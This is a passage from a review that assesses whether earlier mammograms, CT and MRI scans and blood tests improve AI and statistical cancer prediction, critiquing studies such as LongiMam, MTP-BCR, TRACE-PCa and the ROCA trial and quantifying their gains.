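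Adding prior exams raised the AUC in dense breasts, where white tissue can hide a tumour, and lowered it in non-dense breasts, however many priors were used. Chance could easily explain both results, because the groups contain only about 37 and 30 cancers and the intervals overlap widely. For dense breasts, the interval is 0.627 to 0.814 with three priors and 0.606 to 0.797 with the current exam alone. For non-dense breasts, it is 0.697 to 0.887 with three priors and 0.733 to 0.905 with the current exam alone. A real difference would still make sense, since history could matter more when the current image is harder to read.

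Rakez and colleagues put more weight on another comparison, which divided the women by whether a radiologist's rating of their breast density had changed between any of the visits given to the model. With the current exam and one prior, the AUC was 0.822 (0.746–0.893) among women whose rating had changed and 0.727 (0.632–0.812) among the others. The AUCs were 0.805 (0.715–0.877) and 0.725 (0.613–0.819) with two priors, and 0.813 (0.743–0.877) and 0.701 (0.582–0.822) with three.

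The researchers conclude that density changes give the model useful information, which may be true, but their comparison does not establish it. Cancers may be easier to find in women whose density has changed, in which case the model would do better on them with the current exam alone. To rule this out, the researchers would need to compare the two groups without priors, but they report such results only for the whole test set and for the groups in the table above. The group sizes published with the results for four priors (0.784 and 0.717) are probably a typing error. They repeat the sizes for one prior, with 746 women whose density changed, although density had already changed in 1,527 women within the shorter series with three priors.

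LongiMam is only one design, and it compares mammograms rather coarsely. The researchers shrank each mammogram to 576 by 416 pixels. They also froze most of the encoder after training it on single exams, which limits it in the same way as LoMaR. The model never matches a spot in the current image with the same place in an earlier one. A better method of comparison might therefore gain more from earlier mammograms, and an AUC of 0.767 leaves room for improvement.

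Wang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about detection from a different model, MTP-BCR, which uses up to five earlier exams. For cancers diagnosed within a year in the CSAW-CC dataset, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.86 for a single-exam model, a difference that was not statistically significant. They treat this one-year result as a measure of detection, which they think depends mainly on visible evidence of a tumour.

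### Do priors reduce false alarms from AI?

For radiologists, the main benefit of an earlier mammogram is fewer false alarms. An AUC averages over all recall thresholds, so it can stay nearly the same even when results change at the threshold a clinic uses. LongiMam's AUC was nearly constant, so a large drop in false alarms is unlikely, but Rakez and colleagues report no false-alarm rates to confirm this.

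The tomosynthesis study by Timberg and colleagues is a good model for testing false alarms. Its readers were human, but the researchers counted recalls separately for women with and without cancer. To test AI this way, researchers would choose a recall threshold in advance, then count missed cancers and false alarms with and without earlier mammograms.

Google's mammography AI, tested on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, provides some indirect evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes its performance as particularly strong at first screens, with 39.3% fewer recalls and 8.8% higher detection. Human readers usually have no earlier mammogram at a first screen, so the AI's advantage there may reflect a weakness of the readers as much as a strength of the software. The result also suggests that AI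 can avoid many false alarms without an earlier mammogram, which would leave less for one to improve.

### Risk prediction

The last four rows of the LongiMam results test something closer to risk prediction, because the model was given only normal mammograms, the latest typically taken about a year before the cancer appeared. Adding a second mammogram to the most recent normal one raised the AUC from 0.644 to 0.674, ten times the largest gain in detection. The intervals overlap widely, so this is only weak evidence, but the detection and risk results come from the same women and nearly the same model.

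Earlier models had already improved risk prediction by using prior mammograms. LRP-NET did better with four prior mammograms than with fewer or with a simple average of the four, though its small dataset had a far higher proportion of cancers than real screening. LongiMam reached similar AUCs from priors alone on a much larger and more realistic dataset, but it did best with two priors, not four. PRIME+ (Lee et al., 2023) had a C-index of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for a single-exam model.

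Wang and colleagues reported MTP-BCR's results in more detail, over several periods. The table compares MTP-BCR with their single-exam model, which follows Mirai's design, on CSAW-CC. Both models used only images in this test.

| Cancers counted | Single-exam model | MTP-BCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Within 2 years | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Within 7 years | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
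| Within 7 years, leaving out the first year | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Within 7 years, leaving out the first two years | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The advantage grows as already visible cancers drop out, as one would expect if earlier exams matter more for prediction than for detection. However, the two models differ in more than their access to earlier exams. Wang and colleagues also trained MTP-BCR to estimate the risk for each breast and to perform several related tasks, such as recognising features that radiologists record. On their own data from the Netherlands Cancer Institute, these additions together raised the C-index by 9% over a basic model. Including earlier exams brought the total rise to 15%, so the exams contributed a substantial part of the improvement, but less than half.

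MTP-BCR's best-known result is a ten-year AUC of 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.78–0.82) on 6,311 exams from the same Dutch institute, compared with 0.71 (0.68–0.73) for the single-exam model. This comparison overstates the value of old mammograms because MTP-BCR also used information from medical records, such as family history and earlier treatment. Without that information, its C-index fell from 0.82 to 0.77, compared with 0.73 for the single-exam model, so more than half of its lead came from the records.

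Also, about half of the exams came from women who had already had breast cancer. For these women, a model has to estimate the risk of another cancer in a breast that surgery or radiotherapy may have changed. The results on CSAW-CC, whose cases were first breast cancers, are a better guide to ordinary screening.

Yiqiu Shen and colleagues at NYU Langone Health in New York found a smaller gain with a model for 3D mammograms (tomosynthesis), published in August 2026. The dataset contained about 313,000 exams from about 161,000 women. AuntMinnie reports a five-year AUC of 0.72 when the model used several exams and 0.71 when it used only one, measured on 34,570 test exams. NYU Langone gives these figures as 72% and 70%, so the gain is between 0.01 and 0.02. It was statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant in a test set this large.

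Mirai scored 0.69 using 2D mammograms taken on the same day. The 0.03 gap between Mirai and the longitudinal NYU model reflects any effects of 3D images and different training as well as earlier exams, and at least half of it remains when the NYU model is given only one exam. The longitudinal version also uses the woman's age and breast density, so even its smaller gain over the single-exam version isolates the effect of earlier exams only if both versions used that information.

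However, the women in this dataset had fewer than two exams each on average. Many may have had little or no history for the model to use, so the gain among women with a long series of exams may be larger than the average gain. All the exams came from one institution and from machines made by one manufacturer, Hologic.

Newer papers continue to report improvements. *Longitudinal Multi-View Modeling for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* reports that LMV-Net, which aligns earlier exams in both standard views, outperformed existing methods overall and across groups with different breast density and types of cancer. But these successes are not fully independent, because developers keep using the same two public collections: CSAW-CC, which includes 873 women who had cancer, and the American collection EMBED. A peculiarity of either collection could favour many models at once. LMV-Net was tested on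 both, as were the models in *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (2026) and the alignment methods compared in *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*.

The measured benefit of earlier mammograms also depends on how researchers remove them for comparison. *Longitudinal Risk Prediction in Mammography with Privileged History Distillation* (2026) hides them from models trained on long histories. This shows how much those models depend on earlier mammograms, but it may exaggerate how much a hospital would gain over a good single-exam model, which has learned from the start to work without them.

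### What a gain of 0.01 means for 10,000 women

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 200 of them will develop breast cancer within five years. With an AUC of 0.71, a woman who will develop cancer scores higher, on average, than 71% of the 9,800 who will not. With an AUC of 0.72, she scores higher than another 98 of them, on average.

The effect in a clinic depends on the threshold score for offering extra tests. Assume that each group's scores form a bell curve with the same spread, and that the clinic sets the threshold so that 10% of cancer-free women, or 980, score above it. With an AUC of 0.71, 62 of the 200 future cancer patients would also be offered extra tests. With an AUC of 0.72, 65 would, or three more. Alternatively, the clinic could use the improved model with a higher threshold that still reaches 62 future patients, and spare about 70 cancer-free women the extra tests.

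There are fewer cancers to find in detection. If 60 of the 10,000 women have cancer now, under the same assumptions a rise from 0.77 to 0.78 would mean finding about one more cancer or preventing about 80 of 994 false alarms. LongiMam's best gain was less than a third of that rise, so it would find one more cancer in roughly 30,000 women or prevent about 25 false alarms in 10,000.

### Why a rising score may add nothing

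In June 2026, Constance Lehman and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* that followed women's scores from Mirai, a single-exam model, from one mammogram to the next. The study included 158,807 mammograms from 54,014 women, 817 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year of their last exam. Lehman is also chief executive of Clairity, which has an FDA-approved AI tool for estimating five-year breast cancer risk from mammograms (Proffitt, 2026, *Comparing Women’s Risk Scores Longitudinally Could Significantly Change Breast Cancer Screening*). The company therefore has a commercial interest in this kind of risk score, although the study did not use its product.

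Among women who developed breast cancer, the median five-year AI risk score rose from 2.1% about six years before diagnosis to 6.6% at the last exam, according to RSNA's *Changes in AI Mammogram Risk Scores Over Time*. Among cancer-free women, it stayed between 1.8% and 2.2%. AuntMinnie's *AI risk scores increase over time in women who develop breast cancer* reports an average yearly rise of 1.13 points in women who developed cancer and 0.09 points in those who didn't.

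These results show that the gap between the two groups' scores widens, but not that a doctor who knows the latest score learns anything more from the earlier ones. In the following invented example, 10,000 women each have two scores, and every score is either 1% or 6%.

| Earlier score | Latest score | Women | Later cancers | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 800 | 48 | 6% |
| 6% | 6% | 200 | 12 | 6% |
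| 6% | 1% | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 1% | 1% | 8,500 | 85 | 1% |

The average score rises from 1.6% to 3.0% among the 150 women who develop cancer, and only from 1.3% to 1.5% among the others. Lehman's study shows the same pattern, but here the earlier score adds no information beyond the latest one. A woman with a latest score of 6% has the same chance of cancer whether her score has risen or was always high.

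Now suppose that 56 of the 800 women whose score rose develop cancer, but only 4 of the 200 whose score was always high. The two groups' chances of cancer are then 7% and 2%, so the history is valuable. But the averages are almost the same as before, with the average score of the women with cancer now rising from 1.3% to 3.0%. To tell the two situations apart, researchers have to compare women with the same latest score, or test whether adding the trend improves a prediction based on the latest score.

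Much of the rise also came late. Mammography found 83% of the 817 cancers, so in many cases the last image probably showed the tumour. One 75-year-old woman's score rose from 2.0% in 2015 to 3.6% in 2021, then jumped to 15.3% in 2022, when the cancer appeared as a new mass. Ritse Mann and Xin Wang, who helped develop MTP-BCR, suggest in an editorial quoted by Proffitt that part of the apparent risk signal may be early cancer that has not yet caused symptoms.

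Lehman told AuntMinnie that researchers still need to study whether trends add information beyond a single score. The answer could matter soon, because American guidelines already use single scores. According to RSNA, the 2026 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network recommend that women aged 35 or over with a five-year risk above 1.7% consider breast MRI as well as annual mammography. Taken at face value, Mirai's scores would put more than half of the cancer-free women in Lehman's study above that threshold. A trend could help decide which of them need an MRI, but only if it distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk women among those with the same latest score.

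## Do earlier CT and MRI scans help AI judge lung nodules and prostate lesions?

A lung nodule is a roughly round spot, at most 30 millimetres across, and is easier to compare over time than a whole breast. It usually stands out on CT against the dark, air-filled lung, and software can measure its volume because CT images are three-dimensional. Most nodules are harmless. If one appears on two scans taken a year apart, the main question is whether it has grown.

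Growth alone separates cancers from harmless nodules well. In *Beyond Size and Growth*, Bodard, Baudot and colleagues (2025) ranked nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American trial of yearly CT scans, only by percentage increase in volume and reached an AUC of 0.924. Doctors already act on growth, although measurement errors can make a stable nodule appear to have grown. Lung-RADS, the American scoring system for lung screening, uses a threshold of 1.5 millimetres of added diameter, and the Dutch-Belgian trial NELSON used doubling times of 400 and 600 days. Size and growth also often guide follow-up of nodules found by chance on scans for other complaints, according to *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation* (2025).

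### Nodules of the same size

The clearest early evidence comes from the Radboud nodule model, which Kiran Vaidhya Venkadesh and colleagues published in 2023. They trained it on 10,508 NLST nodules, 422 of them malignant, to estimate the risk of malignancy over three years. *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* compares it with the group's earlier single-exam model and with PanCan, a formula that combines a nodule's size and type with facts about the patient. The test nodules came from a Danish and an Italian screening trial.

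| | Danish trial | Italian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules (malignant) | 129 (43) | 126 (42) |
| Time between scans | 1 year | 2 years |
| AUC of PanCan | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AUC of the single-exam model (95% confidence interval) | 0.85 (0.78–0.92) | 0.89 (0.84–0.95) |
| AUC with the prior (95% confidence interval) | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) | 0.94 (0.89–0.98) |

Both improvements over the single-exam model were statistically significant. In the Danish set, the single-exam model ranked the benign nodule above the malignant one in 15% of pairs, compared with 9% for the longitudinal model. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Performs Better at Classifying Lung Nodules* describes a 78-year-old man with a benign nodule that looked suspicious on the current scan. The single-exam model rated it high risk. The nodule had not changed in two years, and the longitudinal model rated it low risk.

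The AUCs depend heavily on how Venkadesh and colleagues chose the cases. A third of the nodules were malignant, compared with 4% in the training data, and the benign nodules were similar in size to the malignant ones. Matching by size removes the easiest clue in the current exam, which is why PanCan did little better than guessing, but growth can still distinguish the two groups. If a cancer and a scar both measure 9 millimetres today, only the earlier scan can show that the cancer measured 6 millimetres a year ago.

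RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* reports a later study from the same centre, in which Noa Antonissen and colleagues tested a single-exam model on the first scans from the Danish, Italian and NELSON trials. Across all 7,794 nodules, the AUC was 0.98 for cancers diagnosed within a year and 0.94 for all cancers diagnosed during the trials. It fell to 0.79 when the researchers compared the 180 malignant nodules with only 360 benign ones of similar size. An earlier scan therefore has much less to add across a whole screening programme than among the difficult nodules that Venkadesh and colleagues selected. Doctors most need help with those nodules, so the gain of 0.05 to 0.06 is relevant, but it applies to a minority of patients.

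### Google's model and the six radiologists

Four years earlier, Ardila and colleagues at Google had published a model that could also use a previous CT scan. *Enhancing cancer prediction in challenging screen-detected incident lung nodules* (Aslani, Alluri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model searches the current scan, and the previous one if there is one, for possible nodules, then scores them, also using features of the whole lung. The model did better than six radiologists when no previous scan was available, and about as well as they did when one was.

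A plausible interpretation is that the radiologists gained more from the earlier scans than the model did. A radiologist who follows Lung-RADS relies mostly on a nodule's size when there is no earlier scan, and having one adds growth as a second criterion. The model may already have extracted more from the current scan, such as the nodule's texture and edge, which would leave less for an earlier scan to add.

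However, Ardila and colleagues used different patients for the comparisons with and without priors, and the two sets may not have been equally difficult. Bodard and colleagues later reanalysed most of these patients. The radiologists' Lung-RADS scores had an AUC of 0.885 in the set without priors and 0.893 in the set with them. The AUC of Bodard and colleagues' model, which uses only the current exam in both sets, fell from 0.976 to 0.967.

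That small drop suggests that the patients with priors were slightly harder to judge. They were all past their first screening round, and cancers at later rounds tend to be smaller. If these patients were harder to judge, priors helped the radiologists a little more than the rise of 0.008 implies. But differences this small could easily be chance, and the comparison still doesn't show how much Google's model gained from a prior.

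### Cancers from later screening rounds

In NELSON, 5% to 7% of participants had a new nodule at each screening round after the first, according to *A multi-view CNN model to predict resolving of new lung nodules*. About 55% of the new nodules later disappeared, and 4% were lung cancer. A new nodule must have grown quickly, which can happen with infection or inflammation as well as aggressive cancer, so its appearance is a weaker sign of cancer than steady growth in an old nodule. *Incidence rate and malignancy risk in new nodules* (2025) points out that risk formulas for first scans, including PanCan, do not apply to new nodules, which will account for a growing share of positive results as screening programmes mature.

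The Radboud model needs the nodule's position on both scans, so it cannot use an earlier scan in these cases. Aslani and colleagues' model can, because it finds the most suspicious nodule on the latest scan, aligns the scans, and cuts out the same place from each earlier one. If the nodule is new, the earlier cut-outs show ordinary lung. A recurrent network combines the cut-outs, and the model adds features of the whole lung and nine facts about the patient, such as age and years of smoking.

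Aslani and colleagues tested the model on 265 NLST patients whose cancer appeared after the first screening round and 265 people without cancer. Some of the cancers were new nodules and others had been visible earlier. The full model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for a version that used only the latest scan. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 84% and specificity from 77% to 87%, so the improvement was not just a change of threshold. The study did not analyze new and old nodules separately, so it does not show whether a prior scan helps with new nodules.

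The number of earlier scans mattered less. The researchers retrained the model and tested it on 100 patients with nodules of 5 to 10 millimetres, the hardest size for radiologists to classify. Its AUC was 0.77 with three yearly scans and 0.76 without the middle one. Two radiologists also did about as well with two scans as with three.

The test on newer scans is harder to interpret. The model had an AUC of 0.80 on 89 patients, only 18 of whom had cancer, from SUMMIT, a recent London screening study with sharper images and gaps of 3 to 12 months between scans. Aslani and colleagues count this as further evidence for using several scans. The result shows that the model still works on different equipment, but they did not run the single-scan version on these patients, so we don't know whether the earlier scans helped.

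### When the current scan is nearly enough

The strongest evidence against the need for priors comes from Bodard and colleagues' single-exam model. Thirteen of the fifteen authors work for Median Technologies, the French company that is developing it. On NLST nodules that had been visible on two yearly scans, they compared the model's score on the latest scan with several measures of change:

| Measure | AUC |
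|---|---|
| AI score on the latest scan | 0.992 |
| Change in the AI score since the previous scan | 0.989 |
| Change in volume, in cubic millimetres | 0.969 |
| Percentage change in volume | 0.924 |

The AI score from one scan did better than any measurement of growth. (The change in cubic millimetres probably beats the percentage because it also reflects size. A large nodule that grows by a tenth adds more volume than a small one that doubles.)

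Earlier scans may still be useful to AI despite this result. Bodard and colleagues replaced the current score with the change in the score, whereas a longitudinal model uses the current and earlier images together. An AUC of 0.992 also leaves almost no room for improvement. The model did less well on patients from other sources, with an AUC of 0.945 overall and 0.874 among French patients, all of whom had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which damages the lungs. An earlier scan might help more in such patients. The researchers also excluded hazy nodules with no solid part, which often grow very slowly.

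Their results raise a practical objection to relying on growth, because measuring it can mean waiting for a second scan. For nodules that took at least 400 days to double, the model's score on the earlier scan had an AUC of 0.908, while four radiologists reading the scan from a year later averaged 0.861. For the fastest-growing nodules, the radiologists did better with the later scan than the model did with the earlier one. Comparison adds no delay when an old scan already exists, but if the hospital has to schedule a second scan to check for growth, an accurate score from the first could save some patients months.

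### Outside screening trials

Nearly all of these models were trained on data from NLST, whose participants were heavy smokers scanned on a regular schedule. Hospital patients are scanned at irregular intervals, on different machines and for many reasons. In *Performance of Lung Cancer Prediction Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on nine groups of patients from several institutions and found that no model was best in every group. Single-exam models did well in screening, while models that used several scans, or combined a scan with other kinds of data, did comparatively well on nodules found by chance.

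The comparison groups models that use earlier scans with models that add other kinds of data, so it doesn't establish that earlier scans help in routine care. DeepLungIPN, which had the highest AUC in one of the hospital groups (0.943, against 0.889 for the single-exam model Sybil), uses no earlier scan. It combines a CT scan with clinical information and a blood marker. The eight models also differ in design and training, so none of the comparisons isolates the effect of an earlier scan.

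*No winners* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports some weak results for longitudinal models. On NLST nodules, Distanced LSTM had an AUC of 0.727 and TDViT, a transformer that accounts for the time between scans, had 0.797. PanCan, which needs only one scan and a radiologist's description of the nodule, had 0.789. The longitudinal models were also worse at recognising small-cell lung cancer than the more common types. Small-cell cancer spreads so fast that it is often advanced when it first appears on a scan, so there may be no slow growth to detect by comparing it with an earlier scan.

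For nodules suspicious enough to need a biopsy, every model the researchers could test did badly, with AUCs of 0.50 to 0.62. They couldn't test the longitudinal models because too much data was missing. A reliable model would spare some of these patients an invasive procedure.

Sybil estimates the risk of lung cancer for up to six years from one CT scan, and much of the newer work builds on it. *LungEvaty* (2025) presents a transformer that performs competitively on Sybil's test data, but it too uses a single scan, and the paper leaves comparison over time for future work. *Radiomics for Dynamic Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* combines Sybil with measurements of how nodules changed, using 622 scans of 122 patients who did not qualify for screening in the United States. Almost a third had never smoked, so the study covers people whom NLST left out. However, all 122 were later diagnosed with lung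 cancer, so the study can show how risk rises before diagnosis but not how often the same changes would raise a false alarm in healthy people.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CSF-Net*, combine follow-up CT scans with clinical data and report better results than existing methods. In *Cohort-Aware Agents for Individualized Lung Cancer Risk Prediction* (2025), an AI agent chooses among eight existing models for each patient. It can choose Distanced LSTM or TDViT only if the patient has more than one scan, and otherwise uses a single-exam model.

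### Prostate MRI

Prostate lesions are harder to follow than lung nodules because their edges are often unclear on MRI, and some cancers do not show at all. Earlier scans are still common, because many men with low-risk prostate cancer choose active surveillance, which means having regular blood tests, MRI scans and biopsies, and starting treatment such as surgery or radiotherapy if the cancer progresses. Between 66% and 90% of the repeat biopsies show no progression, so a model that could rule out progression from the scans would spare many men an unpleasant procedure.

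Roest, Kwee and colleagues (2022), in *AI-assisted biparametric MRI surveillance of prostate cancer*, tested whether an earlier MRI scan helps AI detect clinically significant cancer, meaning a grade that may need treatment. Few men had two scans, so the researchers first used scans from 1,434 men who had only one to train a network to mark how suspicious each point in the prostate is. They then ran the network on both scans of another 73 men and measured the volume of suspicious tissue and the highest level of suspicion on each scan. A simple classifier used these measurements, and the changes in them between scans, to predict the result of the latest biopsy.

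The network's AUC was 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.61–0.84) with the current scan alone and 0.81 (0.69–0.91) when it also used changes since the earlier scan, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.04). A radiologist with access to the earlier scans had an AUC of 0.69. In one 66-year-old man, the radiologist saw no sign of cancer, but the network measured a lesion that had grown over four years, and a biopsy confirmed significant cancer. The test included only 78 examinations and 21 significant cancers, so different results in a few patients could have erased the network's advantage.

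TRACE-PCa uses a larger group. Zeng, Athreya and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-PCa*, studied 424 men under active surveillance at one American centre, 82 of whom progressed to a higher grade of cancer. The model compares the whole prostate on the first and latest scans, so nobody has to outline a lesion. A twin network processes both scans, and the model then scales each feature of the current one by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the feature has changed:

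gate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(current − earlier)))

If a feature is 3 on both scans, the gate is 0.5 and the model passes on 1.5. If the feature has risen from 1 to 3, the gate is 0.88 and the model passes on 2.6. The model therefore gives more weight to a feature that has increased than to an equally high one that has stayed the same.

TRACE-PCa predicted progression with an AUC of 0.704, compared with 0.579 for a model based on clinical facts alone. The clinical model uses no MRI, so the gap of 0.125 includes more than the contribution of the earlier scan. Zeng and colleagues isolated that contribution by testing TRACE-PCa with some of its inputs removed.

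| Inputs | AUC (standard deviation across five test groups) | Share of flagged men who had progressed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical facts | 0.594 (0.126) | 31.5% |
| Current MRI | 0.623 (0.043) | 28.4% |
| Current MRI and clinical facts | 0.657 (0.057) | 33.9% |
| Current MRI, earlier MRI and clinical facts | 0.704 (0.028) | 39.2% |

Adding the earlier MRI scan raised the model's AUC by 0.047. Zeng and colleagues call comparison over time the largest single contributor to the model's performance, but adding the current MRI to the clinical data raised the AUC more, by 0.063. The clinical data include changes in PSA, a blood protein that can rise with prostate cancer, so even the version without the earlier MRI had some information about the patient's history.

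The gain of 0.047 is also uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between test groups for the version without the earlier scan. Changing the length of one internal list of features moved the full model's AUC between 0.661 and 0.704, a difference nearly as large as the gain from the earlier MRI, and the researchers kept the length that scored best on these same patients. Unless they tuned the single-exam version equally carefully, the comparison is biased towards the model that uses earlier scans. The model also did not outperform radiologists. At the threshold radiologists use for a suspicious scan, they found slightly more of the progressing cancers than the model did, at the same rate of false alarms.

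Roest and colleagues mention an earlier study that predicted progression from changes within lesions that experts had outlined by hand. It reached an AUC of 0.82. Zeng and colleagues tried a similar approach on their own patients, using automatic outlines, and reached an AUC of only 0.618. Their group included men with no visible lesion to outline on the first scan, whom earlier studies of this kind had excluded. High scores from studies of visible lesions may not carry over to everyone under surveillance.

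Research on detecting prostate cancer still focuses on the current scan. In *CONTEXT-PCa*, Huang, Yi and colleagues (2026) plan to test at a London hospital group whether clinical information improves a model that reads a single MRI exam. The information will include changes in PSA but not earlier MRI images, even though some of the men will have had several scans.

### Why the gain is larger than in mammography

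Adding an earlier scan raised the AUC by about 0.05 to 0.08 in the lung and prostate studies that compared versions with and without one. In breast cancer detection, LongiMam's AUC rose by at most 0.003. LongiMam started from a lower AUC than the Radboud group's single-exam model, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the difference.

A better explanation is what the earlier scans contain. LongiMam's earlier mammograms were all normal, so radiologists had found nothing on them that distinguished the women with cancer from the others. In the Radboud tests, every earlier scan showed the nodule, and the cancers had grown more than the benign nodules. The men in the TRACE-PCa study already had cancer when surveillance began, and the model had to detect whether the cancer was getting worse.

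Physical differences between the types of scan also matter, because CT and MRI show a lesion in three dimensions, while normal tissue can hide a tumour on a flat mammogram. Marking the nodule on both scans also helps the Radboud model, but marking isn't essential, since Aslani and colleagues' model locates the nodule automatically and TRACE-PCa works without any marks.

Patient selection probably explains some of the remaining difference. LongiMam's test group resembled an ordinary screening population, while the Danish and Italian nodules were a difficult set in which growth was one of the few clues left. A fairer comparison would test a lung model with and without earlier scans on every nodule in a screening programme. It would also test a mammography model on suspicious spots already visible on the earlier mammogram, with benign and malignant spots of similar size. The gain from using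 earlier images would probably be smaller than 0.05 for the lung and larger than 0.003 for the breast.

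## Do earlier blood tests and health records help?

A blood test result is a single number, so comparing it with an earlier one requires no image alignment. Laboratories usually judge it against a normal range based on other people. A patient's own earlier results can give a narrower range, so a value that is normal for most people may be abnormal for that patient.

How much earlier blood tests help depends on the substance measured. In ovarian cancer, tracking a protein called CA-125 over time detects clearly more cancers than using the latest value alone, although screening this way has not significantly reduced deaths. In prostate cancer, knowing how fast PSA rises adds almost nothing to the latest PSA value. AI models that use whole health records often do better with a longer history, but few studies show whether the improvement comes from tracking changes over time or simply from having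 more information.

### A personal baseline

The average of a patient's past results is an obvious baseline, but it is unreliable after only one or two tests. A common solution is to mix it with the population average:

expected value = w × own average + (1 − w) × population average

w = n × B ÷ (n × B + W)

Here n is the number of past tests, B is the variance among healthy people's usual levels, and W is the variance among one healthy person's results. The patient's own average gets more weight as the number of past tests grows. *Advancing Precision Oncology Through Modeling of Longitudinal and Multimodal Data* (Zhuang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes mixed effects models that use the same idea, combining a population average with each person's deviation from it.

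In an invented example, healthy women have an average CA-125 of 16 units per millilitre (U/mL). The variance between women (B) is 36, and the variance within one woman's results (W) is 9. One woman's three past results average 10. The weight on her own average (w) is (3 × 36) ÷ (3 × 36 + 9), or 92%, and the remaining 8% goes to the average for healthy women, so her expected value is 10.5. Today's result is 22, which is well below the usual cutoff of 35 but about twice her expected value.

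| Past tests, averaging 10 | Weight on her own average | Expected value | Healthy women with this history who would reach 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16 | 19% |
| 1 | 80% | 11.2 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 92% | 10.5 | 0.04% |

The last column assumes that results follow a bell curve. A result of 22 is unremarkable without a history but very unusual when compared with three earlier tests, although it may still have a harmless cause. For a woman whose past results averaged 25, 22 would be slightly low.

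The benefit shrinks if a healthy woman's results vary widely from test to test. If W were 100 instead of 9, 20% of healthy women with three past tests averaging 10 would reach 22, compared with 30% of women with no history, so the earlier tests would hardly change how a result of 22 is interpreted.

### CA-125 and ovarian cancer

The Risk of Ovarian Cancer Algorithm (ROCA) estimates a woman's risk from her series of CA-125 results. Researchers developed it using blood samples from a Swedish screening trial of 5,550 women, according to *MUC16 (CA125)*. ROCA compares each woman's series with the patterns in women with and without cancer. In healthy women, results scatter around a steady level, while a cancer can make the level start to rise. The better a series fits the rising pattern, the higher the estimated risk.

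The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) randomly assigned 202,638 women, 50,640 of them to yearly CA-125 tests interpreted by ROCA. Women at normal risk waited for the next yearly test. Those at intermediate risk had another blood test after 12 weeks, and those at elevated risk had a blood test and an ultrasound scan after 6 weeks. At first, fewer women than planned crossed the risk cutoffs, so the researchers lowered the cutoffs in 2005.

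In *Risk Algorithm Using Serial Biomarker Measurements Doubles the Number of Screen-Detected Cancers*, Menon, Ryan and colleagues (2015) analysed 296,911 yearly screens of 46,237 women, leaving out each woman's first screen. Doctors diagnosed 155 invasive cancers of the ovary or fallopian tube during screening or within a year of it.

| Rule applied to the yearly test | Cancers flagged | Screens that need a repeat |
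|---|---|---|
| CA-125 above 35 | 41.3% | 1.9% |
| CA-125 above 30 | 48.4% | 3.3% |
| CA-125 above 22 | 66.5% | 9.7% |
| ROCA | 87.1% | 10.0% |

The doubling in the paper's title comes from comparing ROCA with a fixed CA-125 cutoff of 35, at which far fewer women need repeat tests than with ROCA. A cutoff of about 21 would have matched ROCA's specificity and flagged 68.4% of the cancers, so using earlier results raised the share detected by about 19 percentage points. The AUC was also statistically significantly higher for ROCA (0.915) than for the latest CA-125 value (0.869).

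This is close to a with-and-without test, because both scores come from the same women. But the comparison somewhat favours ROCA, because ROCA also determined who had further tests. Doctors were more likely to find a cancer within the year if ROCA had flagged it, so a cancer that only a fixed cutoff would have flagged could be diagnosed too late to count. When Menon and colleagues included cancers diagnosed up to two years after the last test, the sensitivity of the whole programme fell from 85.8% to 74.4%.

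Of the 133 cancers the programme found, 70 were in women whose yearly CA-125 was in the normal range. One woman outside that group shows why a personal baseline matters. Her CA-125 was only 29, but ROCA put her risk at one in four, high enough for the trial's rules to recommend surgery. A pelvic MRI was normal, and her doctors returned her to yearly screening. Eight months later she had symptoms and was diagnosed with advanced cancer.

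Other cancers never raised CA-125 enough to be noticed, and no method of comparing results can find a cancer that leaves the marker unchanged. Of the 22 women whose cancers the programme missed, 20 had a normal ROCA risk at their last yearly test, and the median CA-125 was only 13.6.

Better detection did not clearly reduce deaths. *Molecular Biomarkers for the Early Detection of Ovarian Cancer* reports that, after a median follow-up of more than 16 years, women screened with ROCA had 47.2% more stage I cancers and 24.5% fewer stage IV cancers than unscreened women, but the shift was too small to reduce mortality significantly. *Ultrasound Monitoring of Extant Adnexal Masses* reports that PLCO, an American trial that used a fixed cutoff of 35 together with ultrasound, also found no mortality benefit.

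Delay may be part of the reason. The median time from the yearly test to surgery was 12 weeks for women with a raised CA-125 but 30 weeks for women whose CA-125 was in the normal range, who needed more repeat tests. Menon and colleagues cite an estimate that ovarian cancers double in size every two and a half months. At that rate, a tumour would grow almost sevenfold in 30 weeks. Screening also harmed some women without ovarian cancer. Of the 640 women who had surgery because of screening, 441 had normal ovaries or a benign condition, and 20 of those 441 had complications.

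### PSA velocity and prostate cancer

PSA velocity is the rise in PSA per year. American guidelines used to recommend a biopsy for men with a high velocity, even if their PSA was low and a physical examination found nothing. *An empirical evaluation of guidelines on prostate-specific antigen velocity in prostate cancer detection* (Vickers, Lilja and colleagues, 2011) tested that advice on 5,519 men from the control arm of the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial. These men had biopsies whether or not anything looked suspicious, so finding a cancer did not depend on a rising PSA.

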